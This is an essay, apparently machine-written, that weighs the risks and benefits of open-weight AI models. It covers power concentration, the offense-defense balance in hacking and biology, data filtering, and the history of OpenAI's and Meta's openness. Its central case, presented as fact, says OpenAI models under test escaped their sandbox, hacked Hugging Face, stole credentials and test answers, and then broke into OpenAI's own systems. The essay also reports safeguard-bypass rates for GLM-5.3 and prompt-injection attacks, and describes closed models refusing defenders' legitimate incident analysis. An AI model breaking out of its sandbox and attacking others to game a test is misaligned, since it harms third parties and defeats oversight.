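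Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had described this fear that spring in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. People he met abroad worried that an American president might get angry with a country such as Brazil and switch off every public service that depended on American models. Ball called open weights "the insurance policy" in a long struggle over who controls AI, though in this case they would protect against a government at least as much as against a company.

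Anthropic's short-lived policy of secretly giving rival researchers worse answers is a better example of a company's own power. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the policy also affected people debugging AI code, that Fable 5 sometimes passed requests to a weaker model without users being told, and that the documentation didn't mention this. Researchers had paid for answers from Fable and couldn't know whether they were getting them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make such measures visible in future.

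Nobody can secretly change a model that is already on someone else's machine. A company that hosts an open model could still tamper with its copy, but customers can compare its answers with another host's. The developer could also have built a bias into the weights before publishing them, and that bias would be harder to detect.

Public criticism ended the secrecy in this case without anyone getting Fable's weights, but Anthropic kept the restriction in a visible form. Someone who wants a strong model to help build a competitor to Claude therefore still has good reason to prefer one with open weights.

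### Who gains from open models

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) made the best-known argument that openness does little to spread power. They accepted that open AI lets outsiders study, reuse and adapt models, and that it makes some kinds of auditing possible. But they denied that openness alone creates "meaningful competition in AI", because only a few large companies had the resources to build big models and run them for the public. Even the most open non-profit projects usually rented their computers from those companies.

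Widder and colleagues went further and argued that openness can strengthen large companies. A company that releases a model gets free improvements from outside programmers and can make its own methods the standard that everyone else builds on. It can also ask lawmakers to exempt open models from regulation. Widder and colleagues were suspicious because the loudest calls for such exemptions came from many of the same companies that open AI was supposed to threaten. Atkinson, a former lawyer at Ai2, the institute behind the fully open Olmo models, likewise found little sign in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open models disrupt the dominant companies.

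They seem to have been too pessimistic about who could build strong models. Neither DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, nor Moonshot, a start-up, was among the technology giants of 2023. But they were largely right about who could run those models on a large scale. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all signed the industry's open letter, sell the chips or rent out the computers that open models run on, so they can expect to do well whichever model becomes most popular.

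Taboga similarly thinks that open models move profits from one part of the industry to another rather than eliminating them. Over the two trading days after July 15, 2026, as Moonshot unveiled K3, shares in Z.ai fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI fell only 5%, and those for Anthropic fell less than 2%. Fighting between the United States and Iran and a slump in chip shares also affected prices that week, so nobody can say how much of the declines K3 caused. But the pattern suggests that investors saw a strong open model as a bigger threat to other small laboratories than to large companies.

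### Dependence on a few releasers

People who rely on open models can keep the ones they have downloaded, but they depend on somebody else to publish new ones. Alderson warned that fewer companies might do so. Meta had kept its first Muse Spark models closed, and Alibaba was releasing more of its models only through its own service, or there first. Meta has since partly returned to open release. The licence for K3 also sets conditions for businesses with revenues above certain levels, which gives Moonshot some control over who sells access to it.

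Governments could also cut off the supply of Chinese models. The US has considered banning them, and China has considered restricting their export. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

New suppliers of open models do appear. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, presents an open-source model with 375 billion parameters that came first or second among five open models on ten tests, although the comparison left out Kimi K3. The best open model is about three months behind the best closed model. If strong open releases stopped tomorrow, the gap would grow to about fifteen months in a year. The best open model would still be good enough to keep down the price of routine work, but it would be a much weaker check on a company with the best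 model in the world.

### Ball's objection and the replies

Ball calls open weights an insurance policy, but he also thinks they could do a lot of damage if they became too good. *Open-source communism*, by continuouswritting, summarises his argument, made in remarks about Kimi, that customers will stop paying for closed models if open ones match the best of them. The closed laboratories will then struggle to raise money, and frontier research will slow down.

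Somebody would still have to pay for new models. In the Interconnects conversation, Ball and Nathan Lambert considered rich donors, groups of companies, sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds as possible funders. Ball called a global consortium of this kind "democratic socialism" and thought it would probably be bad for the world. Lambert, who builds open models, agreed that the industry would be in trouble if every model were open.

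continuouswritting replies that the value lies in what surrounds a model. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all created programming languages that anyone can use, and none of them had trouble raising money for it. On this view, American laboratories will win customers with better tools and integrations, as Apple does. The comparison is weak on cost, because a programming language is far cheaper to create than a frontier model. Lambert remarks that companies have often given away one product to sell another, but never one that cost a trillion dollars to make.

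So far the evidence is against Ball. Taboga found that in the eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1, people used closed models more and demand for AI chips did not decline. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026, which suggests the industry isn't short of investors. Ball could fairly answer that open models have always been a few months behind closed ones, and that his argument is about what happens if they catch up.

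Even if he is right, people who think the race to build superintelligence is too fast might welcome slower progress at the frontier. Opponents of concentrated power should worry more about governments paying for the strongest models, because those governments would also decide what to train and could use each model before anyone else did. Publishing the weights afterwards would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

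### How much of the risk release removes

Releasing the weights is most effective against ordinary market power. If a company charges too much for routine work, it will lose customers to open models, and if it cuts customers off, many of them can switch. For people who can run or rent a good copy and don't need the best model, release probably removes more than half of the risk of being overcharged or cut off. It does little to weaken the companies that own the computers, and may well make them richer.

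Releasing the weights does much less to prevent a seizure of power. Citizens who download a model don't get a ruler's robot soldiers, and, as Goertzel objected, they don't get any say over the company building the next model. Release could help more against an executive who secretly uses an unreleased model, since other people could have models only a few months older.

This allows a rough guess at *r*, the share of the catastrophic risk from a sole controller that release removes. Suppose 60% of that risk comes from people who control armies, police and infrastructure, and release removes 5 to 10% of that part. Suppose the other 40% comes from people with exclusive access to a superior model, and release removes 25 to 50% of that part. Then *r* is between about 0.13 and 0.26, far below the 0.8 in the earlier illustration. If the illustration's other numbers stay the same, release would do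 net good only if fewer than about one in 190 attempts at catastrophic misuse succeeded when *r* is 0.26, or one in 380 when *r* is 0.13. The threshold in the illustration was one in 60.

Someone who thinks a corporate coup is more likely than a military one would put *r* higher. It would also be higher if the leading companies published their own best models, because nobody would then have exclusive access to anything better. They currently keep those models closed.

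## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

The comparison depends on how much danger release adds as well as how much it removes. In the earlier illustration, the added danger depended heavily on *s*, the chance that an attempt at catastrophe succeeds. Publishing a model could raise or lower *s*, because defenders can download it too. The industry's July letter said that wide access helps defenders, and Amodei replied that the opposite was at least as likely. The answer seems to differ between hacking and biology, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

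### What decides the balance

Knowing how to stop an attack doesn't help until the defence is in place. If a carmaker learns that thieves can unlock its cars with a cheap radio, its engineers may find a remedy within a day. The thefts could stop that week if the cars accept updates over the internet, but they could go on for years if every car needs a new part. AI can speed up the engineers' search for a remedy much more than it can speed up the work of fitting new parts.

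A remedy is also worth more if it protects everyone at once. The carmaker's update protects even owners who have never heard of the thefts, whereas a steering lock protects one car and may just send the thief to the next one.

Attackers also differ in how many attempts they get. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. That person is a serious threat if a try costs a few dollars and nobody notices the failures, but a much smaller one if each try takes a year and risks arrest.

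Finally, people can repair some kinds of damage but not others. A company with good backups can restore files that a criminal has encrypted, and a bank can refund a defrauded customer, but nobody can undo the deaths in a pandemic.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

In a 2019 article, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in several kinds of conflict, as both sides invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if two countries share a long border and each has only a few hundred soldiers, invaders can walk through a gap in the defences, but if each has a million, there may be no gaps left.

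They thought the search for software flaws could follow the same pattern, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has a probability *p* of finding any given one, independently of the other side. The defenders repair whatever they find. The attackers are left with the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed, which on average number

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

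That holds only for machines that install the repairs. On a machine that never updates, attackers can use all 100 × *p* flaws they find.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws on an updated machine | Usable flaws on a machine that never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 95% | about 5 | 95 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.9 |

Giving everyone a better model moves both sides down the table. People who update their machines are more vulnerable for a while but end up much safer than they started, while those who don't update only become easier to attack. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more compute than criminals. That would raise the defenders' *p*, but it wouldn't install updates on a hospital's old machines.

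The calculation also shows why it matters who gets a model first. If defenders find 95% of the flaws while attackers find only 10%, the attackers are left with half a flaw on average. If attackers find 95% and defenders find only 50%, the attackers have about 48. Critics of open release can cite the first result, since the owner of a closed model can give defenders a head start. But the second result should worry them, because defenders end up in that position when they can't get a good model and their attackers can.

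Two of the assumptions are doubtful. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search as hard as the attackers will miss fewer of the dangerous ones. Howard's argument for wide access relied on a similar idea. But the number of flaws isn't fixed, because programmers add new ones with every version, and a company that writes more code with AI may add them faster.

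### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a company under attack needed a strong model, but the best ones wouldn't help it. Both sides of the debate about open weights have cited the episode as support for their position.

The incident began while OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that it never meant to release, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. To measure the most they could do, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that customers normally face. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved through the company's research network to a machine that was online. They then identified Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry,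 as a possible source of the test's answers.

They got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run their code. Over a weekend they collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers that support the live service, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got the test solutions they had come for.

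Hugging Face noticed the break-in because an AI system that sorts its security alerts had connected several odd signals. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff first sent the records to leading models through the providers' own services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Investigating a break-in means submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and a filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

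Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate the real damage from the decoys. This took hours, where such work would usually take days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the investigation did not require sending any of the credentials in the records outside the company.

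When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it still didn't know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later.

### What each side can take from it

The incident is good evidence for advocates of open weights. Closed models refused to help a legitimate defender when it urgently needed them, and the attack came from a closed laboratory that had missed several warnings. Axios reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and that the staff on duty then decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's announcement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that "AI safety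 won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

Critics of open weights can reply that Hugging Face's problem was a bad filter, which the providers could fix without publishing any weights. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The reply is reasonable, but approval after an attack is little use, and nobody can identify all of next year's victims in advance. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. A company with its own servers and AI engineers can do this, but a dental practice probably can't.

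The attack also shows what a strong model can do with its safeguards off, which is how a criminal would run an open one. OpenAI's models did all this by accident while trying to pass a test. Someone with comparable weights who wanted to hurt Hugging Face could have told the model to destroy the data. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt its research model afterwards and cut off its researchers' access. On July 23, two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. A developer could not shut down copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

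GLM-5.2 was much less capable at hacking than the models that carried out the attack, but it was good enough to analyse the records of the break-in, which is easier than breaking in. Defenders may therefore get much of what they need from open models that are some way behind the frontier. Those models do need to be robust, because text written by an attacker, like the text Hugging Face gave GLM-5.2, can contain instructions meant to take over whatever AI reads it. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tried publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When testers kept improving their attacks, the model resisted for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones.

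### How well GLM-5.3 can hack

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is the most closely studied case of an open model with strong hacking skills. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Hugging Face's experience lends some support to this argument.

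On September 29, Anthropic published its assessment. The company had given GLM-5.3 and its own Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier, the job of building complete, working attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. That is 12% against 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. It is also enough to be dangerous, since an attacker doesn't have to stop at one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten of them would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. (They wouldn't be quite independent, because some flaws are too hard for the model however often it tries.)

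Anthropic also tested the model's safeguards. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their protections on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

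Anthropic sells a competing product, so outside tests are especially useful here. Fasano and colleagues cite a September 17 assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Kimi K3 had led that summer, when CAISI found that it scored 32% on a test of building attacks and beat GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

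The security company Irregular ran the most informative of these tests. It built 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages, so the model had to choose a route, coordinate its steps and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three of them at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, but *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

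Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the higher scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, code memorized in training had helped the model. It could compare the altered program with the original, which is much easier than spotting a flaw in unfamiliar code. The model repeatedly wrote out memorized code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Closed models also use memorized code in this way.

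Memorization may explain an odd pattern in Z.ai's own figures. Axios reported in August that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, where memorization could help, but came behind both on a test of turning vulnerabilities into attacks. The scores probably overstate how well it would find new flaws in a bank's private software. This is only limited reassurance, because most victims are attacked through flaws that are already known. A criminal can use an old flaw against a machine that hasn't been updated since 2024, and a model that remembers the flaw can help.

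### Where are the victims?

Nathan Lambert made the best objection to the alarm over GLM-5.3. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is some evidence against widespread harm, since people would probably have noticed within a month if the model had suddenly turned thousands of petty criminals into expert hackers. But the Hugging Face case shows how little a missing attribution proves. Hugging Face had 17,000 recorded actions, a capable AI to analyse them and some of the best AI engineers in the world, and it still couldn't tell which model had attacked it. It found out because OpenAI admitted responsibility. A criminal gang using a downloaded model won't do that, and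 Z.ai can't see what the gang does with its copy.

There is better evidence that criminals use AI in general. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that malicious actors and government-linked groups were using AI tools to help with real cyberattacks, citing the AI companies' own security analyses. Those companies can see misuse of their own models, so the evidence comes from closed ones. Misuse of open models is much harder to estimate, and Lambert's confidence and Anthropic's alarm both depend on how much of it there is.

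### The balance in hacking

Several features of hacking should favour defenders in the end. One fix protects everyone who installs it, software makers can install many fixes within days, and victims can usually recover from the damage. Given enough effort, the number of flaws in an important program could fall very low, as the last row of the table suggests.

But the world isn't in the last row yet, and attackers gain more from an unreliable tool than defenders do. A criminal can throw away failed attempts, so a model that builds a working attack one time in eight is still valuable to him, while a model that repairs a hospital's software correctly only seven times in eight is dangerous to use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that this unreliability keeps defenders from trusting AI in the systems that attackers are most likely to target.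 The same paper cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term.

Wide access to the strongest hacking models probably helps attackers more at first and careful defenders more later. This supports giving defenders a new model before everyone else, for at least as long as it takes most people to install the fixes. It doesn't support keeping such models from the public forever, because that would leave small defenders in Hugging Face's position with no Chinese model to turn to. The time available for this head start is also shrinking, since the lag in hacking that AISI measured in mid-2026 was shorter than the 6 to 10 months seen during most of 2025.

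All of this assumes that the damage can be repaired. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for a month in winter would cause deaths that restoring systems from backups couldn't undo. The GLM-5.3 tests don't show that an open model can do that, but a model that completed all 13 of Irregular's scenarios would be more worrying.

### What GPT-OSS could do in biology

For biology, the natural benchmark is the tests OpenAI ran before it released GPT-OSS in August 2025. To learn how dangerous a hostile user could make the model, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with other models. GPT-OSS came close to o3, OpenAI's best closed model at the time, and to human experts on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The company released the model even though it accepted that doing so could somewhat increase the biology capabilities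 available from open models.

That test covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which biologists learn from failed experiments and textbooks tend to leave out. People who thought amateurs couldn't make biological weapons had often argued that this kind of knowledge was too hard to acquire. By the summer of 2025, a model that anyone could download could answer written questions about it almost as well as an expert.

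Closed models advanced further, and their developers became less sure that they were safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded government programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The companies' failure to show that these models were safe doesn't prove that they were dangerous. The same paper quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger as saying that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

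Open models are only months behind closed ones, so the best open models at the end of 2026 are probably at least as knowledgeable as the closed models that got extra safeguards in 2025. This inference rests on general ability and could be wrong for a model whose developer left biology out of its training. The direct evidence is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this doesn't show whether its answers would help anyone build a weapon.

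### Making a pathogen and fielding a vaccine

In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei's argument about biology is mainly that an attacker with a capable model might need far less time than the people making a vaccine. Operation Warp Speed, his best case for the defence, had almost unlimited money and the cooperation of several of the world's largest drug companies.

The history of the COVID-19 vaccines should worry people who expect AI to help defenders keep pace with attackers. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing the vaccine and building up production took nearly all of the eleven months before authorisation, and billions of people then had to be injected. An AI that could design a perfect vaccine in a second would have saved less than a week.

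An epidemic can spread widely in eleven months. If 100 people have a disease and the number of cases doubles every week, about 100 million people will have caught it after 20 weeks. Lockdowns and masks would slow it down, and very few diseases could keep up that pace for long, but an attacker could choose one that spreads well. So biological attacks lack nearly everything that makes hacking manageable. Defenders are slow to install the defence, the damage is permanent, and a vaccine against one virus usually doesn't protect against the next.

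The usual reply is that knowledge was never the main obstacle. A would-be attacker still has to get the materials, equip a laboratory and do delicate work by hand, which a chatbot can't do. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but there is no record of anyone catching the disease, because the sect had used a harmless vaccine strain. Amodei might answer that this is the kind of mistake a good adviser would have caught.

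Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the other group. The models clearly didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

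This trial is the best available evidence that hands-on skill still matters, even though models get expert-level scores on tests. A model may be able to explain exactly why an experiment failed and still be unable to help someone who doesn't notice that it failed. But only four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might need only the ideas.

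The materials-and-skill reply is therefore a good reason to think that *s* is low for amateurs today. It is a much weaker reason to think that publishing models with deep knowledge of virology will stay safe, because materials get cheaper and more laboratories will do delicate work with robots or sell it as a service. It also doesn't support the claim that wide access helps defenders, since a physical bottleneck would slow vaccine makers too.

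Defenders in biology also need wide access much less than defenders in cybersecurity do. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, and no developer could vet them all. The people who design vaccines and track outbreaks work for a far smaller number of laboratories, companies and public agencies, so a developer could give most of them access to a closed model. It would leave out some, particularly in poorer countries, but that drawback is small compared with the risk of giving everybody the same knowledge. Wide access to the most dangerous biological knowledge therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders, if it helps either.

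### Making released models safer

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with enough effort, so a developer that wants to publish a powerful model safely has to control what information the model contains. The simplest way is to filter the training data. If that data includes nothing about dangerous viruses, removing the model's safeguards won't reveal any knowledge of them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews how well filtering training data has worked. Several research groups have used filtering to reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology. One group, led by Kyle O'Brien, filtered its data with less than 1% of the computing power it later used to train the model, but the filter also removed many harmless documents. The effects of filtering seem to last better when developers remove material on a whole field of science than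 when they target narrow scientific topics or general habits such as politeness.

Filtering failed in the most important case, GPT-OSS, where OpenAI's researchers tried a version of it and found it ineffective. It is hard to say why filtering worked elsewhere but not there, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the model has learned the forbidden material despite the filter, and may have to start again. A company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars will be tempted to release the model anyway.

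It is also unclear whether filtering will keep working as models improve. Language models can be surprisingly good at combining facts they have read separately, so a large enough model might work out some of what its developer left out of the training data.

Separable modules are a newer idea. A developer would train the model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in one removable part, then delete that part before publishing the weights. The developer could keep the complete version for vetted virologists, whereas with filtering they would have to train a second model. The research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei mentioned takes this approach, but he gave no results in his statement, so it would be rash to base a release on it yet. A thief could also steal the complete version.

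Both methods suit biology much better than hacking. Most AI users would never miss detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious, but programmers need to know how software fails. *Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security at all. If a developer removed everything that helps attackers, the model would probably have been useless to Hugging Face in July.

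## How developers' positions changed as their models grew stronger

Relying on open release as a protection means relying on developers to keep publishing their weights. OpenAI and Meta both argued for sharing AI widely, later kept important models closed, and have since published weights again. OpenAI's founders had discussed becoming less open before they had anything to sell, though critics often treat these reversals as proof that the companies never meant what they said.

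### What OpenAI's founders planned

OpenAI's launch announcement of December 11, 2015, as it now appears on the company's website, says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement on the day of the launch, has "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible". It isn't clear who changed the wording or when. The announcement promised less than many people remember. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents, but it did not commit to releasing every model.

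*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders were more cautious in private. In June 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest, but that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. Musk agreed. In November, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

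On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay against making AI open and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his OpenAI co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the company's research director, restated Alexander's worry that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer build an unsafe AI, and offered no counter-arguments. As AI gets closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the whole exchange.

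OpenAI's leaders were making the argument from danger almost seven years before ChatGPT, so they didn't invent it to protect that product. But Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The founders publicly presented openness as a way to stop a few people from controlling AI, but at least one of them privately also valued it as a way to hire researchers away from richer companies.

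OpenAI's founders didn't hide their plan to become less open. In March 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term but might later hold back a potentially dangerous technology. Musk approved the answer.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI started to retreat from openness before it had a model that anyone considered dangerous. In 2018, it dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from the mission statement in its tax returns (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*).

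In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent text, but published only the smallest version. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the model in stages gave the company time to study risks and benefits before publishing a larger version. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a medium version followed in May, a large one in August and the largest in November. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI warned that malicious use of the August version could change its plans. It published the largest version after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far" (*GPT-2 1.5B release*).

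OpenAI had worried that GPT-2 might be dangerous, looked for evidence of harm, found little, and published the weights, as a company that responds to evidence should. But keeping the largest version private would have protected little anyway, because several outsiders had already copied GPT-2 in whole or in part.

By then, OpenAI had signed a contract that limited its openness for a different reason. According to *Musk v. Altman*, a pretrial ruling in Musk's lawsuit published by FindLaw, the agreement that accompanied Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year. The model could not be open source during that time. The restriction lasted a year regardless of what the model could do, so it is hard to explain as a safety measure.

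When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size. It gave two reasons in the technical report, quoted on downes.ca: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever emphasised the danger. When The Verge asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong", and argued that it made no sense to open-source something that would become "extremely, unbelievably potent". This is strange, since he had predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open for roughly this reason. Perhaps he meant that OpenAI had shared too much for too long. The blogger who quotes him on timboucher.ca concluded that a for-profit company shouldn't own such a potent technology either.

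In STVP's *Open source vs closed source AI* (2024), a guest at Stanford was asked whether safety or money had driven OpenAI's decision to close its models. The guest said that models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, that the field was in a "competitive phase", and that safety would become the reason later. This is good evidence that competition mattered more at first, because anyone defending OpenAI could easily have said that safety came first.

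### What Musk's lawsuit did and didn't settle

Musk sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a closed-source business. In a ruling published on FindLaw, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted that OpenAI's founders had said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". Musk said he had given about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and remain a non-profit. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to trial.

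The evidence included a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft went on to finance OpenAI's business, so Scott had no obvious reason to take Musk's side.

OpenAI (2024) used Sutskever's email in its defence, writing that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (AI with general human-level abilities) and quoting Musk's reply, "Yup". The post's main text ends the Sutskever quotation just before the words about recruitment. The email undermines any claim that Musk expected OpenAI to publish everything forever. But it describes what OpenAI should do as it got close to building AGI, and doesn't show that GPT-3 or GPT-4 was close enough.

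In closing arguments, OpenAI's side also said the company had removed "open source" from its founding certificate to avoid accelerating competitors' progress, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The motive could be either safety or commercial advantage, since a laboratory would want to slow down a rival if it feared the rival was careless, as Bostrom's work on openness suggests, or if it feared losing customers.

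The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk testified under cross-examination that his own AI company, xAI, had not open-sourced its most current models, according to The Mendocino Voice. Both men who said in 2015 that many AIs would be safer than a few have since run companies that did not open-source their newest models.

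### OpenAI returns to open weights

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August the company published GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

GPT-OSS was far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, so OpenAI can't have been applying a fixed limit on how capable an open model may be. It could have been judging marginal risk. In early 2023 the weights of GPT-4 would have given criminals something they couldn't get anywhere else, whereas GPT-OSS added little to the open models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published. But OpenAI also had less to lose commercially from publishing GPT-OSS, because rival models were already free, whereas publishing GPT-4 would have given up a large lead.

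OpenAI's next apparent reversal, in July 2026, was a smaller change than it looked. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and OpenAI then signed the industry's letter in support of them. But OpenAI's spokesperson had already told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", and had asked for a national system for testing models quickly. The warnings and the signature were compatible, because a company can believe that open models carry risks and still oppose banning them.

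It can also have business reasons for both. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI didn't want the government to decide which models companies could offer. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had seen Anthropic's models go offline.

### Meta's turn away from open weights and back

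In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep a small number of companies from holding all the power. But Nolan notes that he had said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open-source AI after a significant change in its capabilities. He had also explained that openness was easy for Meta because releasing its Llama models didn't hurt its revenue, whereas it would hurt the revenue of a company that sold access to its models.

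A year later, Zuckerberg called for care about what Meta open-sourced, citing the "novel safety concerns" that superintelligence would raise. Meta then kept its first Muse Spark models closed, and in July 2026 it began selling access to Muse Spark. Meta therefore stopped publishing its leading models around the time it had one to sell and Zuckerberg expected AI to become more dangerous.

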